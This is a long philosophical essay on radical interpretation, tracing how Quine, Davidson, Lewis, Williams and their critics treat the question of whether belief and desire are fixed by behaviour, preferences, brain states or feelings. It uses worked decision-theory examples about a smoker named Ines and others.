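Ines's mother and her tobacconist disagree about what she wants, but they both understand her language. Quine asked how much an observer could learn without already knowing the speaker's language. In his example, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rabbit runs past and a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai". A translator might write down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" also fits everything the speaker agrees to or denies, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts. The translator could point to an ear and then a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would seem to favour "rabbit", unless the words the translator takes to mean "is the same as" really mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". Quine therefore held that no fact makes either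 translation correct, although a sensible translator will choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier.

Quine's student Donald Davidson extended the translator's task to include beliefs and desires. In *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection, Davidson (2004) asks how an interpreter could work out what someone means, believes and wants without knowing any of the three at the start. He called this radical interpretation.

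### Three unknowns

Suppose Ines agrees with the sentence "Light cigarettes are harmless". She may have a false belief about cigarettes, or she may use "harmless" to mean what other people mean by "legal". If we knew what she meant by the sentence, we could work out what she believes, and vice versa, but we can't work out either from her agreement alone.

Choices combine belief and desire in the same way. Davidson imagines wanting to see into the next valley, which he could do for certain by climbing a hard mountain. An easier mountain might have the same view. If the hard climb is halfway in value between an easy climb with a view and an easy climb without one, he will take the easy mountain only if he thinks it more likely than not to have the view. So an observer could use his choice to learn something about his beliefs if they knew how he valued the outcomes, or something about his values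 if they knew his beliefs.

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician, had shown how to find a person's beliefs and desires from choices alone. Suppose Ines doesn't care how a coin lands for its own sake, and is indifferent between winning a prize if it lands heads and winning the same prize if it lands tails. Then she must think heads and tails equally likely. An observer can use her choices among bets on the coin to measure how much she values other things, and then use those values to measure how likely she thinks other events are.

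But to offer Ines a bet, the observer has to describe it and know that she has understood. Psychologists who ask students to choose between bets assume that the students understand them, but Davidson thought experimental results had repeatedly challenged this assumption. He wanted a theory that didn't depend on it.

### Why charity comes first

An interpreter with three unknowns has to assume something about the person. Davidson assumes charity, the principle that we should interpret people as largely reasonable in what they believe and want. If Ines nearly always accepts a compound sentence when she accepts both its parts, and not otherwise, the interpreter should take the word joining them to mean "and". On that reading, she reasons correctly with the word. If rain regularly causes her to accept a certain sentence, the interpreter should start by supposing the sentence means that it is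 raining, which makes her right about the weather.

Davidson argues that interpretation requires charity, because a person can't have a belief, even a false one, without many true ones. To be wrong about a disease, Ines must be right about enough other things for us to say she is thinking about a disease at all. Someone whose beliefs were all false or all contradicted one another would give us no reason to attribute any particular belief to her.

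This makes rationality more fundamental for Davidson than it is for Dennett, whose observers assume it because it helps them predict. But Davidson still expects people to reason badly when they are distracted or tempted, or when they have a lot to remember. He even allows that Ines may judge that she should stop smoking, all things considered, and light a cigarette anyway. To explain this, he suggests that a mind has partly independent parts, so that a desire in one can cause an action without being a good enough reason for it. A charitable interpreter can therefore call Ines weak-willed, but he must find enough good sense in the rest of what she thinks and does for that description to apply.

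### From preferred sentences to beliefs and desires

In a 1980 essay, Davidson combined decision theory with his theory of interpretation in what he called a unified theory. Its evidence is which sentences a person would rather have true. Ines might rather have "I stop by summer" be true than "I smoke until I am 80". An interpreter could record this preference without understanding either sentence, just as he could record that she prefers one closed box to another. But her preference depends on all three unknowns: what the sentences mean to her, what she thinks would be the case if each were true, and how much she would like that.

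To separate them, Davidson used a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey, which does without bets. Jeffrey gives every proposition a probability, P, and a desirability, V, which is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. Davidson applies both to sentences. If *s* and *t* cannot both be true, the desirability of "*s* or *t*" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

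V(s or t) = [P(s)V(s) + P(t)V(t)] / [P(s) + P(t)]

Nobody is pleased or sorry to learn that it will either snow tomorrow or not, so tautologies like this have a desirability of 0. Since "*s* or not *s*" is a tautology, it follows that

P(s) = 1 / [1 − V(s)/V(not s)]

Davidson's example shows why this makes sense. He wants "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" to be true about as much as he wants "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow" to be true, but he would mind far more if the first were false. Suppose each has a desirability of 1 if true, but if false, the first has a desirability of −1,000 and the second −0.01. The formula then gives a 99.9% probability that there will be no war and about a 1% probability that he will find a quarter. He is not very pleased to hear that there will be no war because he was already nearly certain of it.

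To use the formula, the interpreter has to know which of Ines's sentences is the negation of which. Davidson finds a way to discover this too from her preferences. A sentence and its negation can't both be more desirable than a tautology, because their weighted average is 0. Suppose Ines has a connective, *, that joins any two sentences, and that she never prefers both *s* and *s* * *s* to the sentence

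(t * u) * ((t * u) * (t * u))

whichever sentences *s*, *t* and *u* are. Suppose also that she never ranks both of them below it. If her connective is one whose effect depends only on the truth or falsity of the sentences it joins, Davidson argues, it must mean "not both". Then *s* * *s* means "not *s*", and the long sentence is a tautology. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "if" from "not both", so the interpreter now understands all these words.

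He can also work out how probable and how desirable Ines finds every sentence, though he doesn't yet know what any of them means. To learn that, he watches what changes her confidence. If she becomes nearly certain of one sentence in a downpour, and less certain of it when she can hardly see out of the window, the sentence probably means that it is raining. If her confidence in it also rises when she accepts another sentence, the second sentence may mean that something is pattering on the roof. Links like these help him interpret more abstract words. Once he can interpret "I stop by summer", he knows what Ines wants as well as how much she wants it.

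Davidson meant this procedure to show that interpretation is possible in principle from evidence that doesn't already include what someone believes, wants or means. He did not think that anyone learns a language by following it.

Even so, it is hard to see how the interpreter would get this evidence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, are puzzled about how he could tell whether someone picks a sentence because she wants it to be true or because she believes it is. Davidson answers that an interpreter who used the wrong test would find no intelligible pattern in the results and would have to try another. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also report Wlodek Rabinowicz's objection that the theorem behind Jeffrey's theory needs more propositions than any language has sentences. Even a complete record of Ines's preferences among sentences would therefore not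 meet the theorem's requirements.

Choices can also mislead an interpreter about what someone would welcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, describes a game between you and your twin, who thinks very much as you do. You get 5 each if you both act nice and 1 each if you both act nasty. If only one of you acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose you are 90% sure that your twin will do whatever you do. Then the news that you will act nice has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the news that you will act nasty has a value of only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice has no effect on your twin's, and whatever she does, you get more by acting nasty. Most people who have thought about such games conclude that if you care only about yourself, you should act nasty, even though you would rather learn that you will act nice.

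An interpreter who saw you act nasty and took this as a sign of which sentence you preferred true would therefore misread you. Broome thinks Jeffrey's theory is a good account of how people value prospects, even if it fails as an account of how they should decide. Davidson could accept this, but he would then need a way to find out which sentences people prefer true other than by watching their choices.

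### The freedom that remains

Suppose the interpreter has somehow learned all of Ines's preferences, and they fit Jeffrey's theory perfectly. They will usually still fit more than one assignment of beliefs and desires. If P and V fit her preferences, so do

P′(X) = P(X)(cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

for any numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that meet three conditions, which Broome takes from the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The quantity *ad* − *bc* must be positive, which keeps the preferences in the same order. For a tautology, cV + d must equal 1, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. And cV(X) + d must be positive for every X, so that no probability falls to zero or below.

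Imagine that Ines considers three ways the next year might go. She might stop smoking, carry on as she is, or smoke more. The interpreter first gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and desirabilities of 1, 0 and −1. He then applies the formulas with *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1/2 and *d* = 1:

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stops | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| She carries on | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
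| She smokes more | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| She stops or carries on | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |
| She stops or smokes more | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| She carries on or smokes more | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |

The last three rows follow from Jeffrey's rule for "or". For example, the new desirability of stopping or carrying on is (3/8 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0) ÷ 7/8 = 2/7. On both assignments, Ines would most like to learn that she will stop, and next that she will stop or carry on. She is indifferent between learning that she will carry on and learning that she will stop or smoke more. Below these comes learning that she will carry on or smoke more, and last, that she will smoke more.

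The two assignments imply the same preferences but describe different states of mind. On the first, Ines thinks she is equally likely to stop or to smoke more, and would like stopping as much as she would dislike smoking more. On the second, she thinks she is three times as likely to stop as to smoke more, but dreads smoking more three times as much as she looks forward to stopping. If the interpreter sets *c* to −1/2 instead, she thinks she is three times as likely to smoke more as to stop. Her preferences fix only the product of probability and desirability, which is 1/4 for stopping and −1/4 for smoking more on all three assignments.

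Davidson knew that Jeffrey's theory leaves this freedom and thought it appropriate. He compared the indeterminacy of interpretation to the choice between grams and ounces, and elsewhere to that between Fahrenheit and Celsius. But converting Celsius to Fahrenheit keeps equal differences equal. The steps from 0°C to 10°C and from 10°C to 20°C both become 18°F. Ines's three outcomes are equally far apart in desirability on the first assignment, but on the second, the gap between carrying on and smoking more is three times the gap between stopping and carrying on. The freedom in Jeffrey's theory also extends to the probabilities a person assigns, which a change of temperature scale doesn't affect.

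Davidson could reply that beliefs and desires have to change together, as a number and its unit do when 10°C is rewritten as 50°F. Perhaps the two assignments likewise describe the same state of mind in two ways. This is consistent if degrees of belief and desire are only devices for organising preferences, and Davidson does call them theoretical constructs. But people ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether Ines thinks she is more likely to stop smoking or to smoke more.

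Hattiangadi and Stefánsson press this objection with the example of Karla, who wants a successful career. They compare two propositions. One is that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London in December 2020, and the other is the same except that the snow falls in Copenhagen. They argue that Karla's preferences don't determine which proposition she thinks likelier, even if there is a fact about it. But the formula can change the order of the two probabilities only if Karla also cares where it snows. If she finds the propositions equally desirable, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number, and the likelier one stays likelier. The objection survives because most pairs of things that people think about do differ in desirability, as stopping and smoking more do for Ines.

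The freedom disappears when there is no limit to how good or how bad prospects can be. Then *c* has to be zero, because any other value would make some probability negative. *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* gives a geometric test for whether preferences fix a unique set of probabilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are unlimited, and it would be strange if only people with unlimited desires had definite beliefs.

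Once the interpreter understands Ines's language, asking her about bets would be more promising. Suppose she doesn't mind whether he offers her £10 if she stops or £10 if she smokes more. This suggests that she thinks the two equally likely, as on the first assignment. But the inference assumes that £10 is worth the same to her in both cases, and that taking the bet wouldn't affect her chances of stopping. Both assumptions are false on the second assignment. £10 would be worth much more to her if she were smoking more, which makes up for her thinking that outcome less likely. The cafeteria director had a similar problem, because she had to assume that a place at the front adds as much to the appeal of cake as to that of fruit.

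Still, the first assignment is more charitable, because it doesn't require Ines to have such odd attitudes to £10. An interpreter who uses charity to choose between assignments can remove much of the freedom. The result is then no longer read off her preferences alone, and a realist and an interpretivist will explain it differently. To a realist, the oddness of the second assignment is evidence against it, and Ines's preferences merely underdetermined what she believed. To an interpretivist, the first assignment is correct because it makes better sense of her. (David Lewis, who also relied on Jeffrey's theory, held that if the freedom left over doesn't match some real confusion in the person, we have yet to find all the constraints.)

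### Why Davidson denies that there are strict psychophysical laws

Davidson thought that no law connecting Ines's wants to her brain could be strict, meaning exact and without exceptions. So if her preferences don't settle what she believes and wants, then on his view we can't use a strict law about her brain to settle it. He accepted that we rely all the time on rough generalisations linking mind and body, such as that a blow to the head causes confusion, other things being equal.

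His argument depends on charity. Suppose that everyone who has wanted to stop smoking has been in a certain brain state, N, and that scientists propose a law that anyone in N wants to stop. They then find a man in N who has never tried to stop, says he loves smoking, feels no regret and would refuse a pill that ended his craving. Only the scan suggests that he wants to stop. If the law were strict, the scan would outweigh all the usual evidence of what someone wants. Davidson's view is that we should give up the law, because interpreters have to fit a desire into a largely reasonable pattern, a test that physicists don't apply to brain states.

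Davidson accepts that physicists also fit their measurements into patterns. When we measure lengths, we assume that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. A single exception would undermine the whole system. But he thinks interpreting people differs from measuring rods, because people don't agree on all the standards of rationality and have to use their own standards even to compare them with someone else's.

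Davidson nevertheless rejected dualism. He believed that Ines's desire for a cigarette causes her to walk to the shop, and that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers them. If no strict law mentions desires, the law must apply to her desire under a physical description, so her desire must be a physical event. He called this view anomalous monism. It is "monism" because it holds that there is only one kind of event, and "anomalous" because it holds that no strict laws cover mental events under their mental descriptions.

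The argument is less damaging to realism than it may seem. Geologists also rely on generalisations with exceptions, and nobody concludes that whether a volcano is active depends on interpretation. A realist can dispute the example too. If N had caused people to give up smoking in thousands of other cases, and something was plainly blocking its effects in this man, we might conclude that he wanted to stop without knowing it. We would then be using evidence about his brain to revise our view of what he wants, which Davidson thinks a strict law would wrongly force us to do.

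The physical facts could determine everything Ines wants even if nobody could state a strict law connecting them to her wants. Davidson says that thoughts supervene on the physical properties of our bodies, meaning that thoughts can't differ unless something physical differs too.

### The interpreter's own values

Davidson argues that an interpreter has to find many of his own values and beliefs in other people. The interpreter identifies what Ines wants partly by looking for what causes her to want it, and he assumes at first that similar things move both of them in similar ways. If she seeks out something warm on a cold day, he infers from his own liking for warmth that she likes it too. He also has to describe her desires in his own sentences, which get their content from their role in his own thinking. So if he attributed a desire to her that was unrelated to anything he could see a point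 in wanting, he would have no reason to think he had identified it correctly.

This seems to mean that interpreters impose their values on the people they interpret. As with Dennett's observers, a doctor who cares about health may see a lapse where Ines's tobacconist sees enjoyment. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue more generally that if three people with different beliefs, desires and evidence each interpreted someone charitably, they would undoubtedly reach three different interpretations.

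Davidson replies that we could accuse an interpreter of distorting someone's desires only if we had some other idea of what those desires were really like. He thinks we have none, so the best interpretation anyone can give is as objective as an account of someone's mind can be. He also distinguishes charity from the moral advice to view other people's motives generously. We can follow that advice or ignore it, but only once we have worked out roughly what they want.

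The reply works best for the values that nearly everyone shares. An interpreter who loathes smoking can understand Ines if he knows what it is like to want a break from work or the company of friends. He must share enough of her values to see what attracts her, but he doesn't have to rank them as she does. Davidson says that people need only enough agreement for their disagreements to make sense, and he admits that they may differ more in what they prefer than in what they believe.

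But people who ask what Ines *really* wants usually want to know how she ranks things she values, such as pleasure and health. The interpreter can't settle this by pointing to values he shares with her, because the doctor and the tobacconist share both of those values with her too. Davidson accepts that there may not be "just one correct theory" when several accounts of a person are equally plausible.

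Interpreters may also give up too soon. Davidson holds that a creature we couldn't even in principle understand in terms of our own beliefs and values would not have thoughts at all. He also tells a story, from the travel writer Bruce Chatwin, that shows how badly people can judge this. Charles Darwin took the natives of Patagonia for brutes who communicated in grunts. The missionary Thomas Bridges later found that their language had a complex structure and a vocabulary that nobody had suspected. Davidson's principle does not justify Darwin's mistake, since Bridges showed that the people could be understood. But someone who finds none of his own values in others can't tell from that alone whether he has looked hard enough.

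### Knowing what you want without interpreting yourself

Realists argue from the way people know their own desires. When Nora wants tea, she knows it without watching herself walk to the kettle and concluding that a desire for tea makes the best sense of her behaviour. If wanting tea consisted in being best interpreted as wanting it, realists argue, she would have to know a great deal about her own behaviour before she could know that she wanted tea. They conclude that her desire must be something in her that she can know about directly.

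The argument infers what makes something true from how Nora knows it, without enough support. An English speaker can hear that "the cat sat on the mat" is grammatical and "the cat mat sat the on" isn't without surveying how other people talk, but whether a sentence is grammatical still depends on how people talk. Similarly, Nora might know straight away that she wants tea, even if her wanting it depends on a pattern in her whole life.

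An interpretivist must still explain why a person is better placed than anyone else to say what she wants. Davidson's explanation, in *First Person Authority* (1984), rests on a difference between speaking and listening. Suppose Ines sincerely tells a friend, "I want to stop." They both know that she holds the sentence true. The friend still has to work out what she means by it, and may get it wrong. Ines doesn't have to work this out, because her words get their meaning largely from how she regularly uses them. She may sometimes choose the wrong word, but if she were wrong about her own meanings most of the time, there would be nothing for an interpreter to interpret. So we have to presume that she knows what she means. Since she also knows that she holds the sentence true, we must presume that she knows what she wants.

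This is only a presumption, and Davidson accepts that people can be wrong about their own attitudes. It therefore fits the experiments on choice blindness, in which people understood what they were saying but fluently defended choices they hadn't made.

However, the explanation seems to cover only part of what Ines knows. It shows why she knows what "I want to stop" means, but assumes she knows that she holds it true. That assumption may be harmless for "It is raining", but people often doubt whether they want something even when they understand the words. Ines may wonder whether she wants to stop or only thinks she ought to, and knowing what "want" means will not help her decide. The explanation also barely covers desires that people never put into words. Nora can know that she wants tea before she has said so, even to herself.

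Critics objected to both Quine and Davidson that indeterminacy conflicts with what people know about their own minds. Davidson can answer with his comparison to temperature. People who use Fahrenheit know how hot it is, even though others could report the same temperature in Celsius. Likewise, Ines knows what she thinks and wants in her own terms, even though an interpreter could describe it in different ones.

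That answer is hard to apply to the freedom in Jeffrey's theory. Suppose Ines says that she thinks she is likelier to stop smoking than to smoke more. On the assignment with P′, she does think this. On the one with P, she finds the two equally likely, and on the one with *c* = −1/2, she thinks she is likelier to smoke more. If the interpreter should choose the assignment that matches what she says, he learns something about her beliefs from her speech that he did not learn from her preferences among the three outcomes. If all three assignments are equally correct, she can understand her own words, speak sincerely, and still have no special authority about which outcome she expects.

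## Does the best interpretation depend on what is inside the head?

Davidson's interpreter learns about Ines from what she says and chooses. David Lewis gave the interpreter far more information. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an ordinary man called Karl and asked how the physical facts about him determine what he believes and wants. The interpreter may know the state of every part of Karl's body, his surroundings, his ancestry, and what he would have done if things had gone differently, but may not be told what Karl thinks or what his words mean.

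### Karl and the two principles

Lewis's interpreter relies on two principles, as Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023). Under Rationalisation, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, for example, he should have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. Under Charity, Karl should believe and want what he ought to, given the life he has led.

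To apply charity, Lewis suggested comparing Karl with ourselves. Some common way of learning from experience should lead roughly to our beliefs and to Karl's, given our different lives. Likewise, some common set of basic values should produce our desires and his, given our different beliefs. Karl can therefore want things that we don't. If he believes that the gods send rain in return for goats, he may want to sacrifice a goat, but only because he values rain much as we do.

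The correct interpretation is the one that best satisfies both principles together. If several tie, it is indeterminate which of them is true of Karl. Lewis conjectured that at most one interpretation could satisfy both principles perfectly. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson quote his example of someone whose desires might really be indeterminate, a compulsive thief.

### Why other people matter to what Karl wants

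Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, decided that he had been wrong to consider Karl on his own. He compared Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator. A certain state of the hardware counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of the same make. In a defective calculator, the state might occur without its usual effects. Lewis thought that the number would still be in the register, even though someone who examined only that machine would have no reason to say so.

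Similarly, Karl wants fame if he is in the inner state that counts as a desire for fame in human beings generally, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not attribute that desire to him. The interpreter therefore needs a scheme, a rule that assigns beliefs and desires to anyone based on their physical state. The best scheme is the one that best interprets everyone, including what they would do in other circumstances, and Karl has whatever desires it assigns to him.

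This gives Lewis a possible answer to Davidson's example of the man who loves smoking but is in the brain state found in everyone who wants to stop. Davidson would give up the law connecting that state with the desire. Lewis could say that the man does want to stop, as long as the state has its usual effects in nearly everyone else.

Lewis knew that this would sound odd, because what Karl wants seems to be a fact about Karl that shouldn't depend on what causes what in other people. But it also seems possible for a mental state to occasionally fail to have its normal effects. Lewis's compromise was that Karl's state is entirely inside him, but what makes it a desire for fame depends partly on other people, and cases like his have to be rare.

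Pautz describes a case that tests this compromise, although his target is a later theory. Sally is a prehistoric human with no language. All her life, seeing a lion has put her into a certain brain state, which has made her run. One day a pebble triggers the state and she reaches for the pebble. Nothing she feels, does or would do at that moment has anything to do with lions. If the state still means what it usually means, she secretly believes for a moment that a lion is there. Pautz finds this impossible to accept. Karl's desire for fame is easier to believe in, perhaps because we imagine he sometimes feels wistful about it. If he never did, his case would look much like Sally's.

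It is also unclear who belongs to Karl's kind, which might be all human beings or a narrower group. Lewis said that no rule settles every such case, and that if different choices of kind give Karl different desires, his desires are to that extent indeterminate. If human brains turned out to differ enormously in how they work, Karl's kind might include only Karl and the ways he might have been.

### Lewis's robust realism

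Lewis was a functionalist who took the causal role of each mental state from folk psychology, our ordinary understanding of people. On his view, a desire is whatever inner state comes close enough to playing that desire's role. According to Elliott, Lewis thought we label these states with contents, such as "wants coffee", to keep track of what they do, much as we label temperatures with numbers.

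Most of the work of assigning labels falls to what Lewis called principles of fit. In a simplified version, *P* is how probable Karl finds each complete way the world might be before he has any evidence, and *U* is how much he values each. Once he has evidence *e*, the appeal of doing *b* is

V(b, given e) = the sum, over every way *w* the world might be, of P(w, given b and e) × U(w)

*P* and *U* fit Karl if, whatever evidence he received, he would do something with at least as much appeal as any alternative.

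Suppose Karl stays at home instead of walking to the café. He may want coffee but think the café is closed, or he may not want coffee much. In the first case, suppose coffee has a utility of 10 for him, the walk has a utility of −2, and he thinks there is a 10% chance that the café is open. Going then has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so he stays in. If he looked out of the window, saw the café's lights on and became 90% sure it was open, the expected utility of going would be 7, and he would go. In the second case, suppose coffee has a utility of only 1. Going would then have an expected utility of −1.1 even after he saw the lights, so he would still stay in. The two interpretations imply different things about what Karl would do if he saw the lights, and this difference matters even if he never looks out of the window.

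Fit still allows too many interpretations. For example, Karl might not care about coffee and just have a basic desire to stand near lighted windows. To exclude interpretations like this, Lewis added principles of humanity, which create a presumption against strange desires and expectations. He thought it would be unintelligible to crave a saucer of mud for its own sake. He also excluded desires with gerrymandered contents, such as a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks.

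Elliott argues that these principles, though they resemble rationalisation and charity, describe the usual causes and effects of inner states and do not define Karl's wants in terms of his behaviour. In "Reduction of Mind" (1994), Lewis rejected the view that people's desires are simply those that make best sense of how they are disposed to behave. He objected that it replaces inner causes with patterns of dispositions. "I too am a robust realist about beliefs and desires," he wrote, and elsewhere he called his own 1974 article too behaviouristic.

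Whether this makes Lewis an interpretivist depends on the definition, and Elliott doubts that the label is much use. Lewis was one if interpretivists need only hold that standards of rationality help to define belief and desire, but not if they must hold that wants consist in patterns of behaviour. He said in 1983 that to desire fame is to be such that the best scheme for your kind assigns you that desire, which is very nearly what interpretivists say. But he thought the scheme should work by identifying desires with physical states. On this view, Ines's desire to stop smoking is a real state inside her that causes her to sign up for the course, and a standard of interpretation helps to make that state a desire to stop. Lewis therefore seems to have been a realist about the state itself, but closer to an interpretivist about what makes it a desire for one thing rather than another.

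### Why Sally wants the tomato and not mud

Robert Williams developed Lewis's sketch into a detailed theory in a 2020 book, which he summarizes briefly in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021). He starts with perception. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms up. The bend represents a temperature because it has the function of being produced by that temperature. In the same way, a state of Sally's visual system represents something red and round if it has the function of responding to red, round things. Similarly, Williams holds that the states that control her movements represent the movements they have the function of causing.

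Desires need a different explanation. A man who wants world peace may fail to bring it about because his influence is limited, even though nothing in him has malfunctioned. Williams therefore proposes that the states between perception and movement have whatever contents make the person most rational.

Williams requires the best interpretation to make a person both structurally rational, meaning that her attitudes fit together, and substantively rational, meaning that she responds to good reasons. Pautz (2021) illustrates the difference with Sally, who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. An interpreter could say that she believes a tomato is there and wants to eat it, or that she believes a chunk of mud is there and wants to eat mud. Both interpretations make sense of her reaching out. The tomato interpretation is correct because what she sees gives her a good reason to believe a tomato is there,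 and she has no good reason to want to eat mud.

Williams thinks he needs substantive rationality because perception and movement concern only what is nearby. An interpreter could claim that Ines hardly believes in anything beyond her immediate surroundings and cares about nothing beyond them. On this interpretation, when she posts a birthday card to Australia, she wants only for it to drop into the box. This would make sense of every movement she makes. Williams replies that she would then be ignoring excellent reasons to believe in, and care about, the rest of the world.

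Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, calls this overkill. If Ines's perceptions already represent distances, and she can use the same representations in thought, she can think about things she can't see. Someone who can see 100 metres can add distances and think about something 200 metres away. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers that perception doesn't settle what she means by "a metre apart". Some other relation might match being a metre apart everywhere she or her ancestors have been, but differ from it further away. Her perceptual state could equally well have the function of responding to that relation.

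Another of Chalmers's objections matters more for desires. We can easily imagine people with no morals, and fairly easily imagine people who never learn from experience. It is much harder to imagine someone who can't draw the simplest logical conclusion or who never takes the means to her ends. Chalmers concludes that logic and means-end reasoning help to determine what people believe and want, but is sceptical that morality does. Williams, however, counts moral reasons among good reasons. Suppose a man gives to charity, and everything he would ever do fits both a desire to help people and a desire to feel superior to them. Williams's standard favours the kinder interpretation. It still allows for villains, because no kind interpretation fits their conduct, but it seems to rule out anyone having worse motives than their conduct requires.

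Chalmers would rather explain the content of an inner symbol by the inferences a person makes with it. For example, a symbol might mean "wrong" because judgements that contain it lead to blame. Williams accepts several local explanations like this, but doubts that anyone can say which inferences matter for every concept, including "cat" and "game".

### Would a hidden difference change what Nora wants?

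In his 2020 book, Williams assigned contents to individual inner states rather than to the person as a whole. Block's machine looks up every reply in a giant list and has no inner states that match ours, so Williams could deny that it has beliefs and desires.

Pautz thinks that this makes what people believe and want depend too much on the hidden workings of their brains. Suppose people think in an inner language that they can't observe, and for ten seconds your inner words for "red" and "green" swap places throughout your brain, without affecting anything you experience, say or would do. Pautz argues that Williams's theory implies that you would be seriously mistaken about colours for those ten seconds without noticing. The same argument applies to desires. If Nora's inner words for "tea" and "coffee" swapped in this way, the theory would imply that she briefly wanted coffee, even though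 she would still feel like someone who wants tea and would make tea as usual.

Pautz therefore suggests interpreting people only by facts nearer the surface, such as their conscious experiences, what they do and would do, and which sentences they accept, aloud or in their heads. A person's simple attitudes are the ones in the best interpretation of those facts, and people acquire more sophisticated beliefs by accepting sentences of a public language. On this view, Block's machine has no beliefs because it isn't conscious.

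Williams conceded that a person could have beliefs and desires without a separate inner state for each. But he imagined a creature that had all of Sally's conscious experiences but whose behaviour came from a giant list. He called it "as dumb as a toaster" and denied that it would share her beliefs and desires. In his revised theory, the interpreter first finds out how creatures of a given kind think, for instance in something like sentences or something like maps. The correct interpretation is then the most rational one of the type that fits that way of thinking, so hidden facts still matter.

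This revision doesn't obviously help with Nora, if people do think in inner words. It is also hard to know how much weight to give anyone's intuitions about a conscious being that runs on a list. The case of the swapped words seems more telling about desires. People who ask what Nora really wants are hardly asking about a difference that she couldn't feel and that would never affect what she drank. (Whether brain data could reveal a difference that matters is a further question.)

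### Comparing how much two people want something

Suppose you prefer running to walking and a friend prefers walking to running. To decide fairly how to exercise together, you need to know whose preference is stronger. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, explains why choices alone can't show this. A person's choices would stay the same if we added the same amount to every value she places on her options, or multiplied all the values by the same positive number.

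Williams imagines two men, Bob and Bob\*, who have led very similar lives. Bob dislikes almost everything, and Bob\* enjoys almost everything. They might value their options like this:

| | Running | Walking | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Bob\* | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Both would run if they could. Given a choice between television and a coin toss that decides whether they run or walk, both would take the coin toss, which is worth −2.5 to Bob and 7.5 to Bob\*. They would always choose alike, because Bob\* values every option exactly 10 points more than Bob does. Yet Bob\* surely wants to run more than Bob does.

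Williams's 2020 theory gets this case wrong. The two men see the same things and their choices have the same results, so they seem to have the same reasons to want things. The most reasonable interpretation would then be that one man wants to run as much as the other.

Williams now adds feelings to the base facts. Under his new principle, you should find it pleasant to a given degree to believe something only if you want that thing for its own sake to the same degree. The same goes for unpleasant feelings and aversions. Bob\* is delighted to be out running, so interpreting him as disliking it would make his feelings clash with his desires, which Williams treats as a failure of structural rationality. He gives structural rationality priority and uses substantive rationality mainly to break ties.

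Pautz suggested that a pleasant experience of something gives a person a reason to want it, but Williams disagrees. People often find honest criticism of their work unpleasant even though they want it, and someone who enjoys the suffering of others has no reason to want them to suffer. Williams's principle is only that feelings and desires should match, and sometimes the feeling should change rather than the desire.

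The principle could help determine what Ines wants. If she feels wretched whenever she remembers that she still smokes, this supports her mother's view that she wants to stop. But the thought may upset her only because it reminds her of cancer. In that case, she wants to avoid cancer for its own sake, and stopping is a means to that. Williams suggests a similar link between desires and the feelings that accompany awareness of something, so the pleasure of her first cigarette might count against her mother's view.

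Feelings can be a poor guide to the strength of desires. Williams discusses a woman who devotes much of her life to fighting climate change but gets angrier about someone who pushes in front of her in a queue. He replies that her anger partly reflects how immediate the offence is, and that any remaining mismatch is a real irrationality, which his principle correctly identifies. A more basic problem is that Williams assumes everyone's pleasant and unpleasant feelings lie on one scale. Someone who doubts that we can compare Bob's desires with Bob\*'s may also doubt that we can compare their feelings.

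### Bold Karl and cautious Karl

In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci argue against a view that Lewis, Williams and Pautz seem to share, on which Karl's beliefs and desires are the ones that make him most rational, given his evidence and his dispositions to act. Philosophers disagree about whether the same evidence can ever justify more than one opinion, and Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that the view fails either way.

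Suppose that evidence does sometimes leave a choice about what to believe. Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry, and he could reasonably either predict that the next one will be green or hold back. Bold Karl makes the prediction and cautious Karl doesn't. They have the same evidence, so the theory implies that they must differ in how they would act. But both go looking for the next emerald. Bold Karl loves green emeralds and expects to find one, while cautious Karl loves blue emeralds as well as green ones and thinks that this one might be blue. Buchanan and Dogramaci claim that the two Karls could share all their dispositions, and even all their desires.

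They probably could not share both. Suppose bold Karl is 90% sure the emerald is green and cautious Karl is only 60% sure. Each can choose either a bet that pays £10 if the emerald is green or a lottery ticket with a 75% chance of paying £10. If £10 is worth the same to them whatever the emerald's colour, bold Karl will take the bet and cautious Karl will take the ticket.

Buchanan and Dogramaci also give a more general argument, which doesn't require the Karls to share their desires. Whatever Karl does, an interpreter can attribute different beliefs to him and adjust his desires to compensate. Someone who insists that bold Karl is only 60% sure that the emerald is green can say that money is worth six times as much to him if it is green. The bet on the emerald is then worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. The ticket is worth 0.75 × (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1) = 3, so he still bets on the emerald. Davidson's interpreter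 had the same freedom over how much Ines valued £10.

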